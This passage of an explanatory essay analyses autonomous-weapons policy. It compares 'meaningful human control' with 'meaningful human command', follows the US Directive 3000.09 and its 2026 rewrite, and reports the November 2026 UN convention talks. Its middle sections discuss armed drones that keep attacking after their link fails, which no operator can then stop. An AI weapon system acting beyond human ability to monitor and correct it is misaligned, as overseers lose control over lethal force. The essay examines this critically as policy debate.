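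If commanders exercise authority mainly by configuring software before a mission, they are responsible for that configuration as well as for individual orders. Few commanders could inspect thousands of weights themselves, so they would need specialists to translate their intent and a way to test the translation.

### Human control or human command

Much of the international debate has used the term "meaningful human control". The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues draw four common requirements from earlier studies. Operators need enough training and information to make good decisions. They also need the ability and enough time to intervene. The system has to be predictable and well tested. Finally, there must be a process for holding people accountable.

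Hepworth and colleagues want to replace this with "meaningful human command", in which a commander would set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would work within them without constant supervision. They credit Devitt with introducing the term in 2023. Devitt modelled the proposal on advance care directives, in which patients record decisions about their treatment before they become too ill to make them, and suggested that commanders could similarly decide in advance what an autonomous system may do.

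Their main argument is that a standard requiring constant intervention would fail when an enemy jams the link or the machine has to act faster than an operator can, which is when armed forces most want autonomy.

The choice between "human control" and "human command" matters most when the link fails. If human control requires an operator who can intervene, armed drones have to hold fire during an outage, whereas human command would let them keep attacking within limits the commander set earlier. Hepworth and colleagues present the change from control to command as an improvement in accountability, but it also permits attacks that nobody can stop.

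They also make the two ideas sound more opposed than they are. Limits on time, area and targets are a form of control even when the commander can't intervene, as in Petraeus and Flanagan's proposal for preset limits. And human command still needs tested software, reports and corrections. A sensible policy could require both, and specify separately which actions may continue without a communications link.

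### The Pentagon's directive

US policy refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon has never formally defined "appropriate". Tan reports that in 2016 the US mission to the UN called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

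This wording fits mission command well, since a commander can exercise judgement before the mission begins. When the Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, the official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive relies instead on testing, limits and senior approval.

The new version that the White House ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. The White House memorandum asks for AI systems that respect the chain of command and requires them to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If applied strictly, this requirement would be hard to reconcile with a weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its link.

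Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum with concerns about a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, suggests that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as NDTV reports. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but doesn't supply them.

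### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the expert group in these talks has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The longer phrase combines the American preference for "judgement" with other countries' preference for "control", and lets the balance between them depend on the situation.

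Governments still use different standards for human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another. These phrases could all describe the same weapon, or they could lead to opposite decisions about whether it may fire during an outage.

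Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, the expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but didn't decide whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that countries hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

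Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The existing laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, apply to autonomous weapons.

If the expert group keeps the phrase "context-appropriate", it will have to decide whether losing contact changes what is appropriate. One rule would let a weapon continue only against targets a person selected before the link failed. Another would let it find new targets inside a preset area for a limited time. Mission command could support either. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block the rule the others prefer.
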